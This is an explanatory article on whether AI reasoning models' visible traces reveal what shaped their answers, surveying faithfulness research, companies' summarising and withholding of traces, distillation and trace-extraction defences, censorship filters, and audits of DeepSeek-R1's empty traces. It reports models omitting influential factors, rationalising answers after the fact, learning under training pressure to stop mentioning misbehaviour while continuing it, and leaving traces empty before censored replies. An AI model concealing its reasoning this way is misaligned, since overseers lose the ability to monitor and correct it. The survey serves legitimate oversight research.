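# Suppressed reasoning in AI reasoning models: do visible reasoning traces show what shaped the answer?

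## What a reasoning trace is and where it can part from the answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. This written reasoning is the reasoning trace, or trace, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought. It reads like the notes of someone who restates a question, tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, among others, have built reasoning models.

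Readers tend to treat the trace as the reasons behind the answer, and so do many researchers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,000 papers on chain of thought from the year to June 2025. They estimated that 21.7% made a central claim that depends on the trace reflecting the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did. Whether a trace can support such a claim depends first on how the model produces it.

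### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reasoning model uses this same process, with a single network, to produce both a reasoning trace and an answer. Only the layout of the text is different: the user's question is followed by a marker that opens the trace, the trace itself, a marker that closes it, and then the answer.

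With x for the prompt, c for the trace and a for the answer, *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) expresses the process as two products, one factor per token:

P(c | x) = ∏ P(cᵢ | x, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

P(a | x, c) = ∏ P(aⱼ | x, c, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

Each token of the trace depends on the prompt and on the trace so far. Each token of the answer depends on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far. Because the software draws tokens at random, a second run on the same prompt can give a different trace. The overall probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the traces the model might have written, a point that *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) makes formally:

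P(a | x) = Σ P(a | x, c) · P(c | x), summed over all traces c

The prompt x appears in both terms on the right. It shapes the trace, and it is also an input when the model writes the answer, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without passing through the trace.

A model does a great deal of computation between taking in text and producing a token, and this computation leaves no written record. At every layer, the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A researcher who has the model's weights can store and study these activations, but they are not sentences, and the one token produced at the end carries only a very small part of the information in them.

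The trace is also an input to what follows, which matters a lot for hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones within a single pass. A result reached in a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into their reasoning.

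The likeness is weaker on easy questions. The network may be able to reach the answer in its activations alone, in which case the model tends to write a trace but doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from the need to write a trace on hard tasks, and even for those tasks they claim only that some of the reasoning must appear in it. Other parts may be left out, including those an overseer would most want to see.

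### How training shapes the trace

Developers teach models to reason this way largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends on the final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct result (a matching number, or code that passed its tests) and another for putting the reasoning between the proper markers. The program then took each attempt's total reward, subtracted the average for the 16 attempts, and divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all have the right format, each correct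 attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Training credits the whole attempt, including the trace. A sentence in the trace becomes more likely because it was part of an attempt that ended well, whether or not it accurately describes the network's computation. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace under this kind of training to activations, because nobody grades it directly. It may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. This makes traces useful to read, but nobody grades them for accuracy as self-reports either.

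DeepSeek took a more hands-on approach to training its next model, DeepSeek-R1. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then alternated further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. Some of the new rewards depended on the trace. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the target language. A separate model scored the safety of the entire response, including the reasoning, while the reward for helpfulness covered only the final answer. Training therefore put some direct pressure on the content of R1's traces, so they are not purely a product of outcome-based training.

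DeepSeek also released distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. It trained existing small models from the Qwen and Llama families to imitate R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen-based ones were trained on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. The distilled models learned R1's way of writing traces by imitation, without the trial and error that produced it. Findings about them are therefore only indirect evidence about R1.

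### What it means for a factor to shape an answer

What shaped an answer is a causal question, and the direct way to settle it is to change something and see whether the answer changes. A factor is operative for an answer when its removal or change, with all else held fixed, changes the probability of that answer. For a factor f and an answer A:

effect of f on A = P(A | prompt with f) − P(A | prompt without f)

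A model might pick option C on a multiple-choice chemistry question in 20% of runs, but in 80% of runs when the prompt also says that a professor favours C. The clue raises the rate by 60 percentage points, which makes it a strong operative factor. Yet the traces contain only chemistry. They include bond energies, an alternative that fails and a conclusion in favour of C.

The clue's effect is measured across the whole set of runs, and applying it to a single run takes some care. Out of 100 runs with the clue, 80 end in C, and about 20 would have done so without it. At least 60 of the 80 therefore depend on the clue, but nothing in a single transcript shows whether that run is one of the 60.

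In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a broader version of the same idea. They change one concept in a question, such as the gender of two candidates for a nursing job, and leave the rest as it was. They then measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also measure how often the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. They define explanations as faithful to the extent that the two measures rise and fall together across the concepts in the question. The weakness of this definition is that it assumes one can change each concept without changing the others. This is not always possible in ordinary text, where a new first name may alter the impression of someone's age or origin along with their gender.

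A factor can also affect the answer by two routes. The clue may leave the traces unchanged and affect only the final choice, or it may make the model write traces that argue for C, with the answer following from that argument. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) emphasize the second possibility in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a trace can carry the clue's influence without mentioning it. The chemistry in such a trace helps produce the answer, but a reader cannot learn from it why the argument favoured C.

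### Four gaps

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an observer may have access to by its distance from the model's computation. The activations are closest, followed by the raw trace, then a processed trace such as a company's summary, and finally the explanation in an interface or report. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information.

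The chemistry example shows that a trace can leave out part of the computation behind an answer. The clue changed the model's answer, but the model did not write the clue down, so even a careful reader could not detect its influence from the trace alone.

The trace can also differ from what users see, because companies may hide it or show a summary instead. Li and colleagues note that a summary can drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the raw trace mentioned the professor but the summary left him out, a user who sees only the summary can't tell whether the trace left him out too.

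The trace can also contradict the answer, as when it argues for B and the answer is C. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call agreement between the two "thought-response consistency" and treat it separately from faithfulness. A disconnect is harder to notice when the trace and answer agree but the answer does not depend on the trace. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes four possible structures relating question, trace and answer. In a causal chain, the question leads to the trace and the trace leads to the answer, which is what most readers assume. With a common cause, the question produces the trace and the answer separately. Full connection combines these two routes. In isolation, the answer depends on neither the question nor the trace.

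Lastly, there may be no trace. A model can open its reasoning section and close it immediately, or solve the problem in its activations and write the answer directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this ability to reason without a trace, called "no-CoT" capability, as one of two rough indicators of how hard a model will be to monitor through its trace. An empty trace contains no false statements, but it also gives no evidence about what shaped the answer. It doesn't show that the network did no work or that nothing in particular influenced the answer.

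### Omissions, false statements and justifications after the fact

It matters how a trace departs from the computation. In the chemistry example so far, the trace fails by omission, because it does not mention the professor. If it had included the sentence "I will set the professor's view aside and work this out independently" while the clue still made a 60-point difference, that statement would have been false. In an after-the-fact justification, the answer is already fixed at C before the trace begins, and the trace then gives reasons for it. Every sentence about chemistry may be correct, but the answer would have been C whatever the trace contained.

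Barez and colleagues rank the severity of these failures in a similar way. They class a trace that rationalises a biased answer as actively misleading, because it presents a different decision process from the one the model used. They describe a trace that leaves out a shortcut inside the network as lossy, but still useful once someone has validated it.

Researchers disagree about how much a trace can omit and still count as faithful. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, but it need not describe every internal computation. They break this definition into four requirements: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, all the critical factors must be included, and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness requirement fits poorly with the others, as they partly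 concede, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a clue. The network's computation is spread over many parts at once, and any step-by-step account has to compress it, so an omission may show only that the trace is incomplete. This objection is reasonable for small influences but much less convincing for a clue that raises the chance of an answer from 20% to 80%. Someone who asks why the model chose C then gets a lot of chemistry but not the main reason. A workable definition is that a trace is faithful if it states the factors that shaped the answer and does not misstate them, with an omission counting more heavily the larger the factor's effect.

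Faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They reasoned that any explanation simplifies what it explains, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge, and every explanation would fail a strict pass-or-fail test.

### Plausible, faithful, monitorable

The same paper is better known for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

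Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. They can't see how the model worked, which is why they need the explanation. Even if users make better decisions with the explanations, that doesn't show that the explanations reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when words were highlighted and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how the system decides.

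Reasoning traces are especially open to this confusion because they contain hesitation and self-correction, which make a person's account of their own thinking believable. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers therefore can't check a trace directly against that computation, and they use proxies instead. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different verdicts.

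Partly for this reason, much safety research aims at something weaker, called monitorability. A model is monitorable when an observer can tell particular facts about its behaviour from its trace, actions or outputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Li and colleagues make the idea testable by requiring a monitor to detect the behaviour in question more accurately than a simple baseline on held-out cases. Monitorability therefore always depends on the monitor. Emmons and colleagues, who take a human reader as the monitor, ask whether that reader can follow the trace (legibility) and whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output (coverage).

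Either property can occur without the other. An agent may misstate in its trace why it deleted a file, and the monitor will still catch the deletion in the log. A trace may also include every factor that shaped a judgement about some computer code, but in terms too technical for the monitor to tell whether the judgement is right. The chemistry model's trace is unfaithful about the professor's clue, yet an auditor who can run the prompt many times with and without the clue will easily find its influence, while a user with only one answer and one trace will not.

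## What companies show, summarise and withhold

A user of a hosted reasoning model sees only what the company's software passes on, which may be the whole trace, a rewritten version, or nothing. The software can also refuse a question or delete an answer without the model's involvement. In either case, the user may be unable to tell what shaped the answer, even if the trace is completely faithful.

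### From o1 to late 2026

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the trace, while developers using the programming interface (API) saw neither the trace nor a summary. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chat service displayed R1's traces in full. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could generate traces on their own machines. Anthropic showed raw traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May. Google replaced the raw traces of its Gemini models with summaries at about the same time.

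The large American companies still withhold raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that covers GPT-5.5, states that the API does not expose it. Developers can request a summary, though for the newest models they may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI. Vercel, whose gateway gives developers access to OpenAI's models, documents a reasoning summary option for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Anthropic omits the thinking text by default on Claude 5 and later models, but developers can switch on a summary.

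Open-weight models (those with published weights), including OpenAI's gpt-oss, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises anyone hosting the model to return the raw trace unless the request asks them to leave it out. The same page says OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". Whether users can see the raw trace therefore depends on who runs the model as well as who made it.

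Developers pay for hidden reasoning. In one sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or 86%, are reasoning that the developer is billed for but cannot read. If a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the developer pays and gets no answer. Anthropic also charges for the full thinking rather than the shorter summary, and warns developers that the billed token count will not match what they see.

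A hidden trace can also affect later answers. In one mode of OpenAI's API, the developer receives the reasoning in an encrypted form they cannot read, and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it left off.

### Why companies hide traces

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's explanation at launch for hiding o1's raw chain of thought. The company had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, and it did not want to show users an "unaligned" trace directly. Willison sees two main reasons in this passage. The model needs to be able to reason about content rules without exposing intermediate steps that break them, and OpenAI does not want competitors to train on reasoning it has paid to develop.

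Another reason for withholding traces is monitoring. OpenAI wants its models' traces to be candid so that it can check them for signs of misbehaviour. Training a model to write more acceptable traces can teach it to stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing it (discussed later). OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against putting strong training pressure on traces, even though some will then be unfit to show to users. It suggests having a second model summarise or clean the trace for display while the company keeps the original. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives the reason for withholding traces only as "for safety".

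This is a good argument for leaving the trace alone during training. It supports hiding the trace only if showing it leads the company to train it to look better. A company that shows its traces to the public will sooner or later want them to look presentable. DeepSeek is a partial example, since it displayed R1's traces and also put some direct training pressure on them. But a company could resist, or give the raw traces to outside auditors without publishing them. If the trace is hidden, customers also cannot monitor it themselves, so the benefit of a candid trace stays with the company.

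Willison wrote that, as someone who builds software on these models, he was "not at all happy" with the decision on o1. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning, and that those who run agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) need it to find the source of errors. He concedes that traces are not always reliable but says they often give the first sign that a process is going astray, so without them a faulty agent runs longer before anyone notices. O'Shei offers no measurements, but OpenAI's research supports him. In its 2025 experiments on coding tasks, a monitor that read the agent's trace as well as its actions was far better at catching cheating than one that saw only the actions. A customer with no trace is limited in the same way as the weaker monitor, though they may also have a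 summary.

### Protecting traces from copying

Competitive advantage has become a much larger part of the case for withholding reasoning since 2024. DeepSeek chose to train its small distilled models on R1's outputs, but a rival can train on a model's outputs without the owner's permission. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee about an Anthropic report on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic reported that they had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Companies that withhold reasoning present this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a copy can reproduce a model's core abilities but may lack its safety measures.

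OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the company's defences and an experiment on how much exact reasoning traces help someone copy a model. The figures come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI had an Astra-class model work through programming and defensive security tasks. It then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the summaries that a user would see and the other on the exact traces. OpenAI tested both on two benchmarks of cybersecurity skill, before and after a light round of reinforcement learning. With the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, the students scored as follows.

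| Stage of training | Benchmark | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Before reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact traces evidently contain something useful that the summaries lack, but it may have little to do with why the teacher gave any particular answer. A student trained on long texts may mainly learn to reason at length, which helps only when the token budget allows it. Consistent with this, when OpenAI cut the budget to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the one trained on exact traces (18.0% against 13.6%).

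OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits how much ability a copier can transfer. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more doubtful. They note that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, before any further training. They found that if the copier continues with reinforcement learning, data that is easy to get from current APIs can improve its model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces would. OpenAI's student models also had reinforcement learning, and exact traces kept their advantage, but the training was light, so the two findings may be compatible. Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence to fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct an approximate trace. If they are right, a summary detailed enough to be useful to customers may also help copiers, and companies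 that want to prevent copying will have a reason to show even less.

To protect its models' hidden reasoning, OpenAI trains them to refuse requests for it and runs separate classifiers on inputs and outputs. It also looks for groups of accounts acting together, and webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier request in an average of 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. They succeeded in 0.2% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) disclosed that outsiders have also recovered hidden traces in real use.

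OpenAI's protections can also cause problems for ordinary developers. On the newer models, if a developer's software changes an earlier part of a conversation, perhaps to shorten it, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that came after the change. The model then has to reason again, which takes more tokens and time and can produce a worse answer. Anthropic introduced similar protections in October 2026 and, according to 日本時事新聞, estimated that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's document gives no comparable figure.

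### What a summary can lose

OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who are not training their own model. An outside researcher who wanted to check OpenAI's summaries against the raw traces would therefore need the company's cooperation, and users mostly have to trust that the summaries are good.

Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. But a summary may preserve the main argument and still leave out what a reader most needs to know. In the chemistry example, the raw trace might mention the professor in one sentence among several pages about bond energies, and a summariser designed to keep the key ideas could reasonably drop that sentence.

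The effect on what a user sees is easy to write down. Leaving aside summaries that invent things, the chance that a summary mentions an operative factor is a product:

P(factor in summary) = P(factor in trace) × P(summary keeps it | factor in trace)

If 40% of a model's raw traces mention the professor and the summariser keeps half of those mentions, he will appear in 20% of the summaries. He would also appear in 20% if another model mentioned him in only 20% of its raw traces and the summariser kept every mention. The first model's traces mention him twice as often, but readers can't detect that difference from the summaries alone. Any experiment that looks for admissions in a hosted model's summaries measures how often the traces contain them multiplied by how often the summariser keeps them, so a low figure may be partly due to the summariser leaving them out.

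Summaries are also easy to mistake for raw traces, because they can be written as though they were the model's own thinking. OpenAI's guide gives a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" It is in the first person, begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm to the reply. The reply is only "The capital of France is Paris." A reader cannot tell whether that idea was in the raw trace, or why it is missing from the reply.

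Displayed reasoning can also be compressed unevenly. Anthropic says the first few lines of Claude 4's displayed thinking are more detailed than the rest. If so, a reader is more likely to see how the model first interpreted the question than a change in its reasoning near the end, which may have influenced the answer more.

Developers complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that the o3 model often returned no reasoning summary even when they had asked for a detailed one. OpenAI's staff first attributed this to a change in the model's behaviour, which they had reversed. After further complaints, they wrote in the same thread that missing summaries were "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools to use. A missing summary is therefore not evidence that the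 model produced no reasoning. The count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI returns with each response is a better guide, because it shows how much reasoning the model wrote even when none of it is visible.

OpenAI's experiment with student models compares summaries and raw traces only indirectly, by measuring what another model can learn from each. Researchers could compare them directly by planting a known clue in many prompts, confirming that it changes the answers, and counting how often the raw traces and their summaries mention it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model and their own summariser. The result would show how much such summaries tend to omit, although OpenAI's or Anthropic's summariser might omit more or less.

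### Blocking outside the model

A company can also block what passes between the model and the user. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues identified where this happens in five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. An automated browser typed all 240 versions into each service five times in March 2025. The researchers decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

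The researchers found blocking at three stages. At the input stage, the service rejects a question before the model writes anything. At the search stage, it stops during or after a web search, before an answer begins. At the output stage, a filter checks the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off or replaces it. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the server sent their browser an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page displayed a warning about inappropriate content instead.

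Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The researchers had chosen the questions to provoke blocking, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday use, and the companies change their services often. The repeated runs are more informative. In DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, a question blocked at the input stage was blocked there in all five runs. Output blocking was much less consistent, and only 29 of the 349 questions it affected triggered it every time. This would be expected if the filter is applied to the answer, because the model's wording varies between runs and only some answers contain the phrases that trigger the filter.

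A restriction trained into a model, by contrast, changes the probabilities of the answer itself. Ablove and colleagues found some examples, which they treat as anecdotal. DeepSeek's model sometimes answered a question about the Great Leap Forward with a stock refusal that it generated in full, like any other reply. When asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, Qwen's model described a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. Refusals were also inconsistent. On average, questions that drew a refusal did so in about three out of five runs.

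A filter is part of the company's service, so it doesn't affect someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Trained-in restrictions come with the weights, and auditors have found them in DeepSeek-R1. A user of the website may be unable to tell a filter from a trained-in restriction. When DeepSeek's service blocked a question at the input stage, the page showed no warning, and researchers had to examine the network traffic to distinguish the block from a refusal by the model. They tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, so their findings apply to the service around R1 and not to R1's own behaviour.

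Blocking also limits what any trace could reveal, because an output filter is separate software that acts on text the model has already written. If Qwen's deleted answer had come with a trace, that trace could have listed every factor that shaped the answer without explaining why the user never saw it.

### Instructions that Grok's traces exposed

But a visible trace can reveal an instruction in the prompt, because the model reads the instruction and can write about it. Companies usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, where the user does not see them. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation. The visible trace referred to an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the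 instruction had existed. He said an employee had added it without approval and the company had since removed it.

A summary might well have left that line out, and if the trace had been hidden, users would have seen only an answer that omitted two names. The trace was useful because it gave people something specific to ask xAI about, but it did not by itself prove that the instruction had changed the answer.

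A second case involved Grok 4 in July 2025. Users who asked for its view on contentious subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, saw it search for Musk's opinions before it replied. This time the system prompt contained no instruction to consult him. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to discourage this. The visible record showed users where the model searched, but they could only guess why until xAI gave its explanation.

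## Audits of DeepSeek-R1: empty traces and omitted content

Because R1's weights and full traces are public, outside researchers can read the traces themselves instead of a summary. In 2025 four teams studied how the model handles forbidden subjects, and all four focused mainly on Chinese politics. Some ran the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, while others ran distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion. Their results conflict, so it matters which model each team ran.

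### Answers with no reasoning before them

On some questions, R1 opens its reasoning trace, closes it immediately and then answers, a pattern known as thought suppression. When a researcher asked the full R1 about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, it left the trace empty and replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. It also left the trace empty when asked to discuss the significance of Tiananmen Square, and apologised that it could not answer.

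Both examples come from *R1dacted*, by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025). The researchers collected questions from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, and dropped any that other companies' models flagged as harmful. They kept only the prompts to which the full R1 responded with an empty trace and either a refusal or a formulaic reply praising China. This left about 10,030 prompts. R1 gave the formulaic reply to 97.3% of them and refused the other 2.7% outright.

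Since the team selected prompts for this behaviour, the collection can't show how common it is. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, taken largely from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. In 66 categories, R1 gave a censored reply to all 30 questions. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, which suggests that direct questions trigger it, rather than the subject alone.

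Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for the same pattern in three distilled models from the Qwen family. They used 1,455 prompts that others had compiled as likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, 513 harmful prompts (requests for help with crimes and the like) and 500 harmless ones. They counted empty traces and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The last column below is the difference between two of their columns.

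| Distilled model | Prompts | Empty trace | Refusal phrase | Both | Empty trace, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Sensitive | 59.8% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Sensitive | 75.3% | 32.4% | 31.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Sensitive | 74.8% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Harmful | 2.0% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Harmful | 5.1% | 23.0% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
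| Qwen 32B | Harmful | 2.9% | 25.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

On harmless prompts, the trace was empty in 1.6% to 3.0% of cases. On sensitive prompts, 33% to 44% of responses had an empty trace and no refusal phrase. The paper's text gives this share as "more than 44%", which is slightly higher than any figure in its table.

When the 32B model refused a harmful request, it wrote some reasoning first about nine times out of ten. In one of the paper's examples, a distilled model wrote in its trace that the request might break its guidelines and that it should decline. When the 32B model refused a politically sensitive request, the trace was empty 95% of the time. Readers can therefore usually find at least a stated reason when the model refuses a harmful request, but almost never when it refuses a politically sensitive one.

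Refusal phrases are a crude measure, because a model can avoid a question without apologising. Cyberey and Evans noticed that answers with an empty trace and no refusal phrase often leaned towards the Chinese government's position. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, found the same problem with a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. When asked about a sensitive subject, the model wrote a paragraph about a healthy internet and vibrant public discourse, with no refusal phrases. García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore replaced phrase-matching with another language model that judged the answers.

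### A disagreement about the distilled models

Naseh and colleagues also ran their 10,030 prompts on all six of DeepSeek's distilled models, including the 7B and 32B models from the table above. At most 0.07% of the prompts produced both an empty trace and a censored reply. The corresponding figure from Cyberey and Evans for the 32B model, counting only explicit refusals, is 41.6%.

The layout of the prompt might explain a gap this size. The choice of prompts can hardly explain it, since the full R1 had left its trace empty on every prompt in the collection. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt with the marker that opens the trace and let the model generate the next token. If that token was a double line break, the trace closed immediately, whereas a single line break led to ordinary reasoning. DeepSeek knows that its models sometimes skip their reasoning, and it advises users to supply both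 the opening marker and a single line break, so that the model doesn't generate that token itself. If the software that Naseh and colleagues used for the distilled models did the same, empty traces would almost disappear.

That explanation is untested but would be easy to check. If it is right, the share of empty traces depends heavily on one invisible character in the prompt, and of two people running the same weights, one could accurately report 75% and the other 0%.

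A separate experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes it plausible that small models can acquire this behavior through distillation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning and 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model then gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It did about as well on mathematics and science tests as a model trained without the 30 examples, but it censored other Chinese political subjects more often and sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions that it went on to answer.

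### What an empty trace indicates

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an auditor could identify refusals from empty traces alone, without reading the answers. The test used the largest distilled model, which DeepSeek built from Llama-3.3-70B, and a balanced set of 300 responses, including both refusals and non-refusals, from a long automated search for topics the model refuses. Of the refusals, 96% had an empty trace (recall), and 60% of the empty traces came with a refusal (precision).

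Assuming that "balanced" means 150 refusals and 150 other responses, those two figures fix the whole table.

| | Empty trace | Trace with content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| No refusal | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

A trace with content is much more informative than an empty one about whether the response is a refusal. Before looking at the trace, an auditor would put the chance of a refusal at 50%. A trace with content lowers it to 10%, since 6 of the 60 responses with such traces were refusals. An empty trace raises it only to 60%, because 64% of non-refusals also had empty traces.

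That 64% is far above the rate for everyday questions, where Cyberey and Evans found empty traces in at most 3% of cases. The responses came from a search designed to find forbidden topics, so many of the non-refusals were probably about sensitive subjects too. Rager and colleagues read the responses that had empty traces but were not refusals, and found some ordinary answers of three sentences or fewer and some longer answers that followed the official Chinese position.

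The results for the Qwen models are much the same. For the 32B model on sensitive prompts, the figures from Cyberey and Evans work out to a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.56 when an empty trace is used to predict refusal. In both families, empty traces accompany refusals, statements of the party line, and some brief, harmless answers. Rager and colleagues think the pattern suggests that the model has memorised approved responses. This would explain why it needs no reasoning, but counting empty traces doesn't show whether a reply was memorised or newly computed in the network's activations.

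### Forcing the trace to be empty

So far this is only a correlation. The question might trigger both the empty trace and the refusal, or the lack of reasoning might itself make the model more likely to refuse. Rager and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with an experiment. They took 100 varied, harmless questions that the 70B model normally answers, closed the trace before the model could write anything in it, and let the model continue. It refused 3 of the 100, including one about types of tea and where they come from.

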